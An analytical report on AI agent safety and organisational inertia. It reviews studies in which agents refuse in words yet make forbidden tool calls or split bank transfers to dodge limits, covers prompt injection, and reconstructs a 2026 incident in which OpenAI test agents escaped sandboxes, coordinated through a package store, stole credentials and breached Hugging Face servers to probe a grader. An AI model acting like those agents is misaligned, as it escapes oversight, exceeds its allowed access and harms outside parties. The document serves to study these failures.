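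For chatbots, it was also reasonable to treat the user as the source of the instructions, so refusal training and input filters could concentrate on what the user asked for. Prompt injection breaks this assumption, because the manager's request is harmless and the harmful one arrives in a supplier's message. A test made up only of harmful user requests would miss this attack. Adding tools to the test doesn't necessarily fix this. Gupta and colleagues point out that their own setup could not produce an instruction hidden in a document that a tool returns.

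A chatbot's environment was mostly sealed because its words went to a screen. An agent can reach everything its credentials open, and people may assume that some other control will work. Models can make the same assumption. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to get around its training and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked it only because the researchers had switched them on for that run.

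Across the experiment, these controls reduced the amount of private data in the models' answers but did not measurably reduce how often the models tried to get it. The sample was too small to rule out a drop in attempts of less than about 10 percentage points. A company that sees no leaks therefore can't tell whether its agent never tried to get private data or the controls stopped it every time, unless it also records the attempts.

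Isolation meant for ordinary software has to withstand accidents, such as a buggy program writing to the wrong folder. It doesn't have to withstand a program that studies the server it runs on and tries out weaknesses until one works. A chatbot could only describe a weakness, but a capable agent can try to exploit it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The weakness need not be a software bug. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an attack that combined individually harmless tool calls into a harmful sequence and succeeded more than 90% of the time. A safeguard that inspects one call at a time can miss such an attack because each call looks harmless.

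Finally, developers could treat an unreleased chatbot as harmless, so having the safeguards ready by release made sense. But an agent can act on its first day of testing, so developers have to assess what it could reach before testing begins.

### The same models with and without tools

Giving a model tools raises the harm from each mistake, and there is evidence that it also changes how often the model breaks rules. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger transfer into smaller ones.

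The researchers gave each model the same requests in three settings. In the first, the model could only write. In the other two, it had a transfer tool, and the simulation let forbidden transfers go through in one and blocked them in the other. There were 50 requests of each of five kinds, and 1,500 runs in all. None of the requests told the model to evade the rules. The table gives the share of runs with the tool in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

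| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

In the chat setting, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules. Mistral did so in 2% of the authority cases and 18% of both the arithmetic and the emergency cases, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. In the emergency cases, Mistral broke the rules as often with tools as in chat, and the large increases from chat to tool use are elsewhere in the table.

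In one example, a model asked in chat to move $2,000 refused because of the $1,000 limit, but when it had the transfer tool, it sent two payments of $1,000. This matters for the office assistant because its owner was relying on the bank's second-signature rule for payments above $1,000 to cap the cost of each failure. That works only if each failure is a single payment. An agent that split a $5 million payment into 5,000 payments of $1,000 would send all of it without a second signature, so the owner also needs a limit on the daily total.

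Yu and colleagues also argue that counting only completed violations hides risk. For Llama's arithmetic requests, they report attempts in 82% of cases and completed violations in 41%. The principle is sound, but these figures support it poorly. They pool 100 runs, and the simulation let forbidden transfers go through in only half of them. If the model attempted violations equally often in both halves, that design alone would produce the 41% figure.

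A more basic limit of the design is that a chatbot with no transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the much-quoted rise from 0% to 85% is partly due to giving the model that tool. It is fairer to compare a model's chat answers about what it will do with its actions when it has tools, and by that measure Llama's behaviour still changed a great deal. The experiment covered one task in one imaginary bank, with two models much weaker than today's best.

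The researchers mention that refusals sometimes appeared alongside prohibited transfers, but don't say how often. Cartagena and Teixeira counted such cases across 17,420 runs on stronger models. When instructed to check authorisation and decline improper requests, the six models refused in writing but still made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the attack runs under those instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where it refused in writing.

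Some of these cases may be less alarming than they look, because the scoring used the model's final message. A model might have opened a record, identified it as private, and then declined to reveal it. Cartagena and Teixeira accept this but argue that opening the record was already a violation. That is right for a patient database, though a model that does not disclose the contents does less harm than one that emails them to a stranger.

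Another objection is that Gupta and colleagues named the tools in their requests, which might have nudged models into using them. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment weakens this objection. They tried requests with and without the tools' names and found a significant difference for only one of six models, GPT-5.2. Elaborate attacks aren't needed to make a model refuse in words while calling the tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, seven open-weight models did this at a combined rate of 33.6% when given plain harmful requests.

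A model can also score well by doing very little. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the attack runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A company that buys an agent will want it to use its tools, so the agent may be much less safe in practice than its overall score suggested.

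Part of the difference between chat and tool use may come from inside the models. Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests in chat. This signal was weaker in four of their five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In the fifth, Gemma, it eliminated 90%, almost always because the model stopped calling the tool rather than making a safer call. Most of the difference between chat and tool use therefore remains unexplained.

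Yu and colleagues chose requests that would put the models under strain, and they expect violations to be rarer in routine use. They warn that an agent may behave well for months because nobody sends it an ambiguous request about a large transfer, and that the company may take this as proof that the agent is safe.

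## Why organisations keep old practices

The office assistant has been releasing small payments on its own since June, and so far every supplier has received the right amount. Anyone at the company could reopen the March assessment, but nobody does. Accident researchers have several theories of why organisations behave like this. People tend to call them all "normalization of deviance", but they describe different processes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

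### How a standard moves

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to describe how a group comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal because nothing bad has followed. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

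Vaughan expected to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", but when she read the original documents, she found people following NASA's procedures. The engineers couldn't observe the O-rings in flight, so they examined them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong, fixed it and flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the fix had worked.

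Each time a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review then compared any new damage with what the previous review had accepted, when it should have used the original design as the standard. If every review tolerates 20% more damage than the last, ten reviews will raise the limit more than sixfold, though nobody has agreed to more than a small increase. Between 1977 and 1986, NASA changed its mind about the O-rings in roughly this way, without noticing as an organisation that it had.

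Vaughan told Times Higher Education that such behaviour "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, she concluded that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. An auditor who checked only whether staff were following procedure would therefore have found little wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to compare the current limit with the original one and ask what justified the difference.

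The hours before the launch are harder to explain this way, because the engineers objected openly. Vaughan answers that they lacked the data to persuade the managers. But a more cautious organisation would have asked the managers for data showing that the launch was safe.

### Drift, cost and effort

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied a different failure, in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The fighters and helicopters used different radio frequencies, which had caused no trouble before. Snook blamed what he called practical drift, in which local practice slowly separates from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to suit its own work and assumes that the others still follow them.

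At NASA, people met to discuss the O-rings and formally accepted the risk. Practical drift can happen without a formal decision, while the written standard stays the same. Suppose the company's rules tell the accounts department to telephone a supplier before changing its bank details. Accounts stops calling because it believes the assistant's software checks the details, while the IT department has left that check out because it believes accounts still calls. Each department saves work, and neither learns about the gap until a thief sends in new bank details. To find it sooner, someone would have to watch what both departments actually do.

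Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained why such changes tend to go in one direction. He pictured work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the financial boundary and staff push it away from the workload boundary, so it moves toward the accident boundary. Everyone notices the bills and the long hours, but the accident boundary is usually invisible until someone crosses it. Extra safeguards can hide it, because removing one of several rarely has any immediate effect.

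Organisations can keep old practices without anyone misreading the evidence. A clerk who must approve 200 of the assistant's payments a day will welcome a higher limit for automatic approval, and so will the manager who pays her overtime. Better training in risk assessment won't reduce her workload or the overtime bill. Fixing the limit at the bank would at least stop them from raising it whenever they are busy.

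An explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured nearly 200, shows how strong cost pressure can be. Operators had overfilled a column, and the escaping petrol formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. Six years earlier BP had ordered a 25% cut in operating costs, which the refinery could achieve only by reducing maintenance, training and safety staff, as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins explains in Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010). Senior managers' pay depended partly on injury statistics, which mostly record slips, trips and falls. The site also had hundreds of gas releases and fires each year, but these did not affect anyone's bonus. The refinery's low injury rate would have reassured the chief executive, who did not understand that it was almost no guide to the risk of an explosion.

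### Near misses that look like successes

The same tower at Texas City had released clouds of vapour six times in the previous ten years. Operators thought four of the releases serious enough to call firefighters. None of the clouds happened to ignite. Investigators looked into every release but did not question the basic design.

The management researchers Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Peter Madsen spent seven years studying near misses in companies, at NASA and in laboratory simulations. Mistake Bank's *Ignoring near misses can lead to catastrophe* (2011) quotes them as reporting that every disaster they studied came after several near misses, most of which managers ignored or misread. This doesn't establish how well near misses predict disasters, since companies that never had a disaster may have had just as many near misses.

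The three researchers distinguish normalization of deviance from outcome bias. Normalization takes repetition, as when someone who uses a ladder with a broken rung feels safer each time he climbs it without falling. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result and paying too little attention to how people made the decision. This bias can occur after a single event, and in someone working alone.

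Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer, whatever the calculated risk. In one of their experiments, students ran a simulated Mars rover day by day, with payoffs that depended on their performance. Everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, so the comparison isolates the effect of knowing about them.

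A near miss should often make an organisation more worried about its system. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that its assistant sends one payment in 100 to the wrong account or one in 1,000. One morning the assistant sends $400 to a stranger, who returns it. That mistake is ten times as likely at the higher error rate, so the company should now think there is a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, that the higher rate is correct. The returned money doesn't change this, because the stranger's honesty has nothing to do with how often the assistant makes mistakes. If the company records the episode only as a payment that ended without a loss, its estimate will hardly change.

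How people hear about a near miss also affects whether they act on it. In later experiments on hurricanes, people who learned of an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to take precautions than people who learned of no near miss. According to Dillon's account on PreventionWeb, the effect reverses when the description emphasises how close the harm came. For example, a manager is more likely to act on "a stranger could have kept the payment" than on "we recovered the payment", though both describe the same event.

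Some organisations do learn from near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airline data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after near misses of a recognised kind, as Georgetown University reports. Some near misses are obvious, such as when a Boeing 747 went off course on the approach to Heathrow in November 1989 and cleared a hotel by about 12 feet. Others are recognised only if an organisation has decided beforehand to count them. Airlines investigate, for example, a crew landing with only slightly more than the required reserve of fuel, as Carl Macrae describes in Risk&Regulation. A company could similarly treat every payment that its bank refuses as a near miss, even though no money has moved.

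### The same argument about AI

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison recommended in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger argues that vendors know a model's output is unreliable, particularly when an attacker can influence what the model reads. They ship agents despite warning customers that these can be hijacked. Because most of the agents' actions turn out well, vendors and customers gradually relax their checks or stop asking for human approval. They mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for robust security.

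This describes many customers well. A company that at first required approval for every agent action and now requires it for none has departed from its own standard, probably because of a run of good results. It may be in a worse position than NASA, whose engineers could examine the O-rings after each flight, because an agent that narrowly avoids following a hidden instruction may leave nothing to examine.

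The theory fits vendors less well. A vendor that puts a warning in its documentation has noticed the danger, and may have decided to let its customers bear it. Google's warning about unexpected purchases by Gemini may be an example. The managers Vaughan studied believed the risk was acceptable. A vendor that publishes a warning may believe this too, or may have published it only because its lawyers wanted one. An investigator would need the vendor's internal discussions to tell which.

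Willison worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused a headline-grabbing economic loss, and he knew of no such loss at the time. Its absence could mean that attacks are harder or less profitable than security researchers think. But it is weak evidence of that if most agents still can't reach much money, because thieves would have had little reason to try. Their incentive grows as companies give agents access to more valuable assets.

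### Going fast now and being careful later

Raymond Arnold, who works on an online discussion forum, argued in 2023 that a developer planning to become careful once its models are dangerous enough will find this much harder than it sounds. He was thinking of plans to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and to stop whenever the next one looks too dangerous. Even if the technical part works, the company has to be able to stop.

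Arnold gives several reasons why an organisation might not follow safety procedures or pause work when it should. Safety procedures slow people down, so staff who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around them. Signs that work should stop may be subtle, and they are especially easy to miss when stopping would ruin a major plan. Managers find it awkward to have employees with nothing to do, and employees may fear for their jobs. Researchers who disagree with a pause can take their knowledge to a competitor.

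Arnold's main evidence on timing comes from Genesis Health System, which ran five hospitals and reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of changing its management and culture. Arnold didn't know exactly how Genesis defined these events, and he later said he assumed its graph of the fall was exaggerated. He still took eight years as a rough minimum. One hospital group can't establish a minimum, and a young company may have fewer habits to unlearn. On the other hand, hospital staff see the patients they harm and badly want to avoid harming them. By comparison, the office assistant went from drafting letters to handling payments in about a year.

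Arnold doesn't think every organisation should be this careful. His forum team works quickly and once broke its front page with faulty code, which he found embarrassing but not very harmful. If the team decided to build advanced AI, he says, it would have to change its culture significantly.

One reader replied that chip designers and makers of driverless cars were a better model than hospitals, because they also build new things and a bad mistake can cost them billions. They often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose members succeed by finding important faults. They release in stages, for example by limiting a car to certain areas and weather until they have tested it in others. If this is right, a company can get some of the benefit by reorganising, without waiting for everyone's attitudes to change.

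Arnold would answer that people cut corners when they follow rules they don't believe in. He is most convincing about decisions that need judgement, such as recognising that a project should stop. His figure of eight years is too pessimistic for simpler controls. The assistant's owner can ask the bank for a daily payment limit today, and the bank will enforce it even if half the office doesn't believe in it.

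### The argument for inertia

All these processes can produce organisational inertia, which means keeping a practice after its assumptions have failed, without a decision to accept the new risk. To show that it happened in a particular case, someone has to establish five things. For the office assistant, they might be these:

1. The practice rested on an assumption. The company accepted the assistant's error rate because a clerk caught most mistakes.
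2. The assumption failed. The clerk left in June.
3. Someone had a signal. In August an accountant noticed a payment to a stranger and got the money back.
4. The practice stayed. The company kept the old error rate and added no new check.
5. Nobody decided to accept the new risk. No manager compared the possible losses with the cost of another clerk and chose the losses.

A warning has to reach someone who can act on it or has a duty to pass it on. The Texas City refinery had a process safety manager who understood the close calls well and had co-written an article about an earlier BP accident at Grangemouth in Scotland. But he didn't report to the site manager, and BP's senior safety experts in London had no power to make the refinery spend money. It is therefore misleading to say that BP knew about the danger, because the people who understood it could not order the repairs.

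The hardest part to prove is that nobody made a decision, because someone may have decided without writing it down. Investigators can check records where a decision would normally leave traces, such as budget requests, risk registers and approvals of new permissions. Even if they find that nobody decided, the company is responsible because it could have assigned someone to decide.

### Three other explanations

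A company facing competition may also keep an old practice deliberately, because the risk makes financial sense for the company. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $2 million in lost sales and remove a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion. The delay would prevent an expected loss of $10 million, so it is worth far more than it costs. But if the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $1 million, and it makes more money by going ahead. Reminding the developer of the danger won't help, because it already knows. Liability for the full damage might help, as might a rule that also binds its competitors.

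Vaughan found no cold calculation at NASA, even though it had both a known flaw and pressure to launch, which is a reason not to assume such calculation too quickly elsewhere. The evidence from Texas City is more mixed. According to Hopkins, the refinery consciously chose not to pay for a flare that would have burned off escaping vapour. Yet the chief executive never learned what the cost cuts had done to safety, partly because people around him thought he didn't want bad news. A decision not to buy a flare is a decision to accept the risk of an explosion only if the person making it understands what the flare is for.

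A failure can also genuinely surprise an organisation. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults in complex systems sometimes combine in ways no engineer could have predicted. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a blocked filter set off a chain of faults, and a tag hanging from a switch hid a light that would have helped the operators. John Downer goes further in Risk&Regulation, arguing that engineers can never be completely certain that their beliefs are true. Some failures will therefore come from beliefs that looked as well founded as any others, with no warning for anyone to ignore.

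Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. Rodney Ledward was a British surgeon who injured many of his patients. A later statistical study of 143 consultants flagged him as unusual in three of five years, but it also flagged eight others, and the researchers cautioned that unusual figures don't by themselves show poor work. An investigator who looks only at Ledward's figures will think the warning was obvious. Downer's argument shows that some accidents are unavoidable, but it doesn't show that any particular accident was, and it is much less convincing when the same kind of accident happens again.

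Sometimes the cause is ordinary error, when someone fails to carry out a sound practice. In 1994 an Aeroflot airliner crashed in Siberia after a pilot let his 15-year-old son sit at the controls, a mistake that was obvious without a theory of drift. Procedures can also contain mistakes. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Germany after an air traffic controller and an automatic warning system gave conflicting instructions. One crew had learned to follow the controller and the other to follow the warning system, so both descended.

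Human error often explains what set off an accident but not why it did so much damage. Someone at an AI company will eventually make an ordinary typing error when configuring a sandbox, and a capable agent could use the gap to reach other people's computers. If the company still relies on one person to type every setting correctly, as it did for chatbots, inertia may be the reason.

### Four questions for any case

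An investigator can begin to separate these explanations by asking what people assumed, when the assumption failed, who had evidence that it had failed, and what changed and when. The table gives typical answers, though a real case may fit more than one column.

| Question | Inertia | Deliberate risk-taking | Honest surprise | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did people assume? | Something that used to be true | That the gain was worth the risk | Something they had good reason to believe | That someone would carry out a sound procedure |
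| When did it fail? | When the system or its use changed, before the harm | Perhaps never, by the company's own accounts | Only the accident revealed it | When someone made the mistake |
| Who had a signal? | Someone who could act or pass it on | The people who decided | Nobody who could have told it from noise | Perhaps nobody |
| What changed, and when? | Little until the harm occurred | The company knowingly went ahead | The practice, soon after the first failure | The mistake, while the practice remained |

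*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to gather some of this evidence. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors include training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the material the agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly; the term describes behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind. If a hidden instruction makes the office assistant pay a thief, the missing filter is a system factor, the thief's message is a contextual factor, and treating the message as the manager's request is a cognitive error.

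Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two failures may need different repairs. To find out which one occurred, an investigator would need the email, the agent's complete inputs and outputs, and any written reasoning the model produced, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

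Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep a log of changes to each model version and the software around it, and to record how an agent got access to each tool. An investigator can use those records to work out when an assumption failed, but also needs emails, meeting notes and interviews to find out whether an accountant warned her manager in August. A quick repair after an accident shows that the repair was possible, but not that anyone had reason to make it earlier.

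Some of the evidence doesn't last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the developer to keep none. If the company finds the missing payment at the end of the quarter, it may know how much the assistant sent but have no record of what it had read.

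## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI had most of the records that investigators of AI failures often lack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the break-in as the first publicly known attack of its kind that AI agents designed and carried out themselves. OpenAI has since published a table of events timed to the minute, so readers can compare each warning with how staff responded.

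The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, and on a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, so that it could measure their full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from a store that OpenAI ran for them, and the store could reach the internet.

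### Signals and responses

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first sign to 20 April, when an agent wrote its own file to the package store. OpenAI does not mention any response to the file.

On 8 May an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get out through the store, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking whether anyone could upload a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had used it to share what they knew and had found a way onto the internet. At about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. Again, OpenAI doesn't describe any action that followed.

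On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the store on 26 June and kept it until 5 July.

The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it late on 4 July. Responders found signs of the break-in the next day, took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store with the known vulnerability fixed. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board.

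On 9 July agents broke out of their sandboxes. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the rest. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected more credentials and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.

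The alert that led OpenAI to discover the intrusion came on 19 July and concerned a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, whose own investigation had already found the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the break-in from Hugging Face.

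### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

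Most of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic grader to check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score.

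OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in April and May and the attack on its own systems. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions and what the agents did. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR says any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

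METR's investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that these agents had made several mistakes, and couldn't rule out that some had lied.

The inquiry is therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents did. It provides almost no evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June or whether they responded sensibly, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for that.

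### Practices that had not kept pace

OpenAI protects the models it sells with several safeguards that it left out of these tests. Filters block hacking, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI showed it. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has some incentive to find that its products are safer than the models it tests internally.

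OpenAI had to switch off the filters to measure hacking, but it didn't have to switch off every safeguard. A reviewer could let an agent attack its assigned target and block attacks on anything else, and the test would still measure most of what OpenAI wanted to know.

OpenAI also gave agents much more time in the tests than customers' agents get, and allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products offer. Agents became more likely to join the message board as they did more reasoning. An agent that stops after an hour may never look for a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI had removed safeguards from its most persistent model before giving it the extra time.

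OpenAI already had a system that could have detected the agents' misbehaviour. It checks the reasoning that a model writes as it works for signs of misbehaviour. AI News described an earlier version that rated each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and alerted staff to anything suspicious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding work before July, but it didn't run on the tests in this incident. The technical report adds that the monitoring work had centred on internal coding.

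OpenAI found that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have paged its security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents' reasoning was often explicit about what they were doing, and there was time to catch them. They set up their new message board on the afternoon of 8 July and got their first data out of Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, about two and a half days later. But OpenAI had improved the monitor with the incident in mind, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch something unfamiliar. A page also helps only if somebody responds by stopping the test. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June had two weeks to stop the test before the breach, but they let it continue. OpenAI has since rewritten its rules for escalating such alerts and paused some of its training.

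OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and it blocked direct connections to the internet. Its weakness was the store, which many separate tests accessed with the same credential, so agents could leave notes for one another there without breaking into anything. OpenAI writes that these controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. They may have been good enough for a model that only downloaded packages.

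### Who had a signal, and what they did with it

OpenAI assumed that a sandbox would contain a model whose safeguards were off, and that agents working on separate tasks would stay separate. Agents were exchanging notes by mid-May and had reached the internet by 26 May, so both assumptions had failed about six weeks before the intrusion began, whether or not anyone in charge knew.

The internal team saw the messages and the internet access in late May, and the responders on 27 June saw the message board. But OpenAI says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. The Texas City refinery had a similar gap between the people with the evidence and the people in charge.

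After the outage, OpenAI closed the hole that the agents had used, told the store's developer about the flaw, and restarted the tests within two days. That was a competent response to a software fault, but it left in place the arrangement that had produced the fault, in which large numbers of persistent agents with few safeguards all used one store that could reach the internet. After 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, shut down the research model, and removed the store from its research sandboxes.

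Surprise explains some of this. The agents used flaws that nobody outside had reported, and OpenAI says it knows of no earlier case of a group of agents mounting an unauthorised attack. In May its staff could reasonably have been puzzled. By 27 June surprise is a much weaker explanation, because people at the company had already seen agents communicate and escape. OpenAI researchers had also raised doubts about sandboxes in 2023.

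Whether OpenAI took the risk deliberately is harder to judge. It switched off the safeguards on purpose, and someone chose to let the June test run. But that person accepted the risk of an attack on another company only if he or she had thought of it, and OpenAI has published no messages or minutes that would show this. There is some evidence that OpenAI was not simply indifferent and could act on a warning when the right people recognised one. The newsletter writer thezvi credits it with pausing a separate internal deployment to build new safeguards, which OpenAI disclosed in the same month.

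Organisational inertia best fits the published record, at least from 27 June to 8 July. One of its five conditions, that nobody decided to accept the new risk, remains unproved. OpenAI also has an interest in this explanation, because missing a pattern is less embarrassing than seeing it and carrying on. The two accounts it published on the same day differ slightly. Early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" according to the technical report, but "should have" according to the shorter summary.

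### Research habits or chatbot habits

A fair objection is that this has little to do with chatbots. OpenAI's engineers knew they were testing agents. They had built sandboxes for agents, with tools for running code and browsing, and had deliberately removed the safeguards. Even the gap in monitoring came from concentrating on coding agents.

Most of that is right. OpenAI had not forgotten that its models could act, but it may still have carried over a narrower idea from chatbots, that the strongest protection can wait until a model reaches customers. In July 2026 its safeguards were still strongest on its products, while OpenAI was running a highly capable model with few restraints in its research environment. OpenAI acknowledges that research often goes without the production safeguards, and its summary lists this among the causes.

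Nobody outside OpenAI has seen how it decided what protection a research test needed. It may have kept a rule from the chatbot years, or written a new one for agents and underestimated what they could do. The case is strong evidence that a practice can become inadequate as models become more capable, but there is little evidence about where this practice came from.

### Containment failure or misalignment

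The incident can be seen as a plain failure of containment. OpenAI told its models to find security flaws, and they found flaws in the enclosure meant to contain them. The security section of OpenAI's technical report comes closest to this view. It maintains that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommends familiar measures, such as giving each program as little access as it needs and never relying on a single barrier.

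Others see the intrusion as a case of misalignment, meaning the models pursued something their developers did not want. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that better infrastructure won't be enough as models improve, that the training has to change, and that nobody knows how to change it.

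The agents' reasoning supports this second view. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then joined it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them soon took part. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused, so the model was capable of refusing.

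Training had probably made the agents' behavior worse. OpenAI found that agents had cheated on some training tasks and received high scores for it. Agents had also probed off-limits systems more often as one of the research model's training runs progressed.

One view recommends better containment and the other better training, and neither looks sufficient alone. The rebuilt store of early July was a containment repair, and agents got around it within about a day of the restart. Removing the store closes that route more firmly, but an agent with real work to do will need some connection to the world. Training is also uncertain, because if changing a model's instructions and surrounding software can cut its attacks a hundredfold, its good behaviour depends heavily on the setting. thezvi finds both severe misalignment and total failures of infrastructure and supervision. That seems right, since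 a sandbox that had been adequate for models that gave up became inadequate when one kept trying.

### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the July intrusion, OpenAI searched its old records for similar behaviour. In September it published six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 6 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more would follow but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in total.

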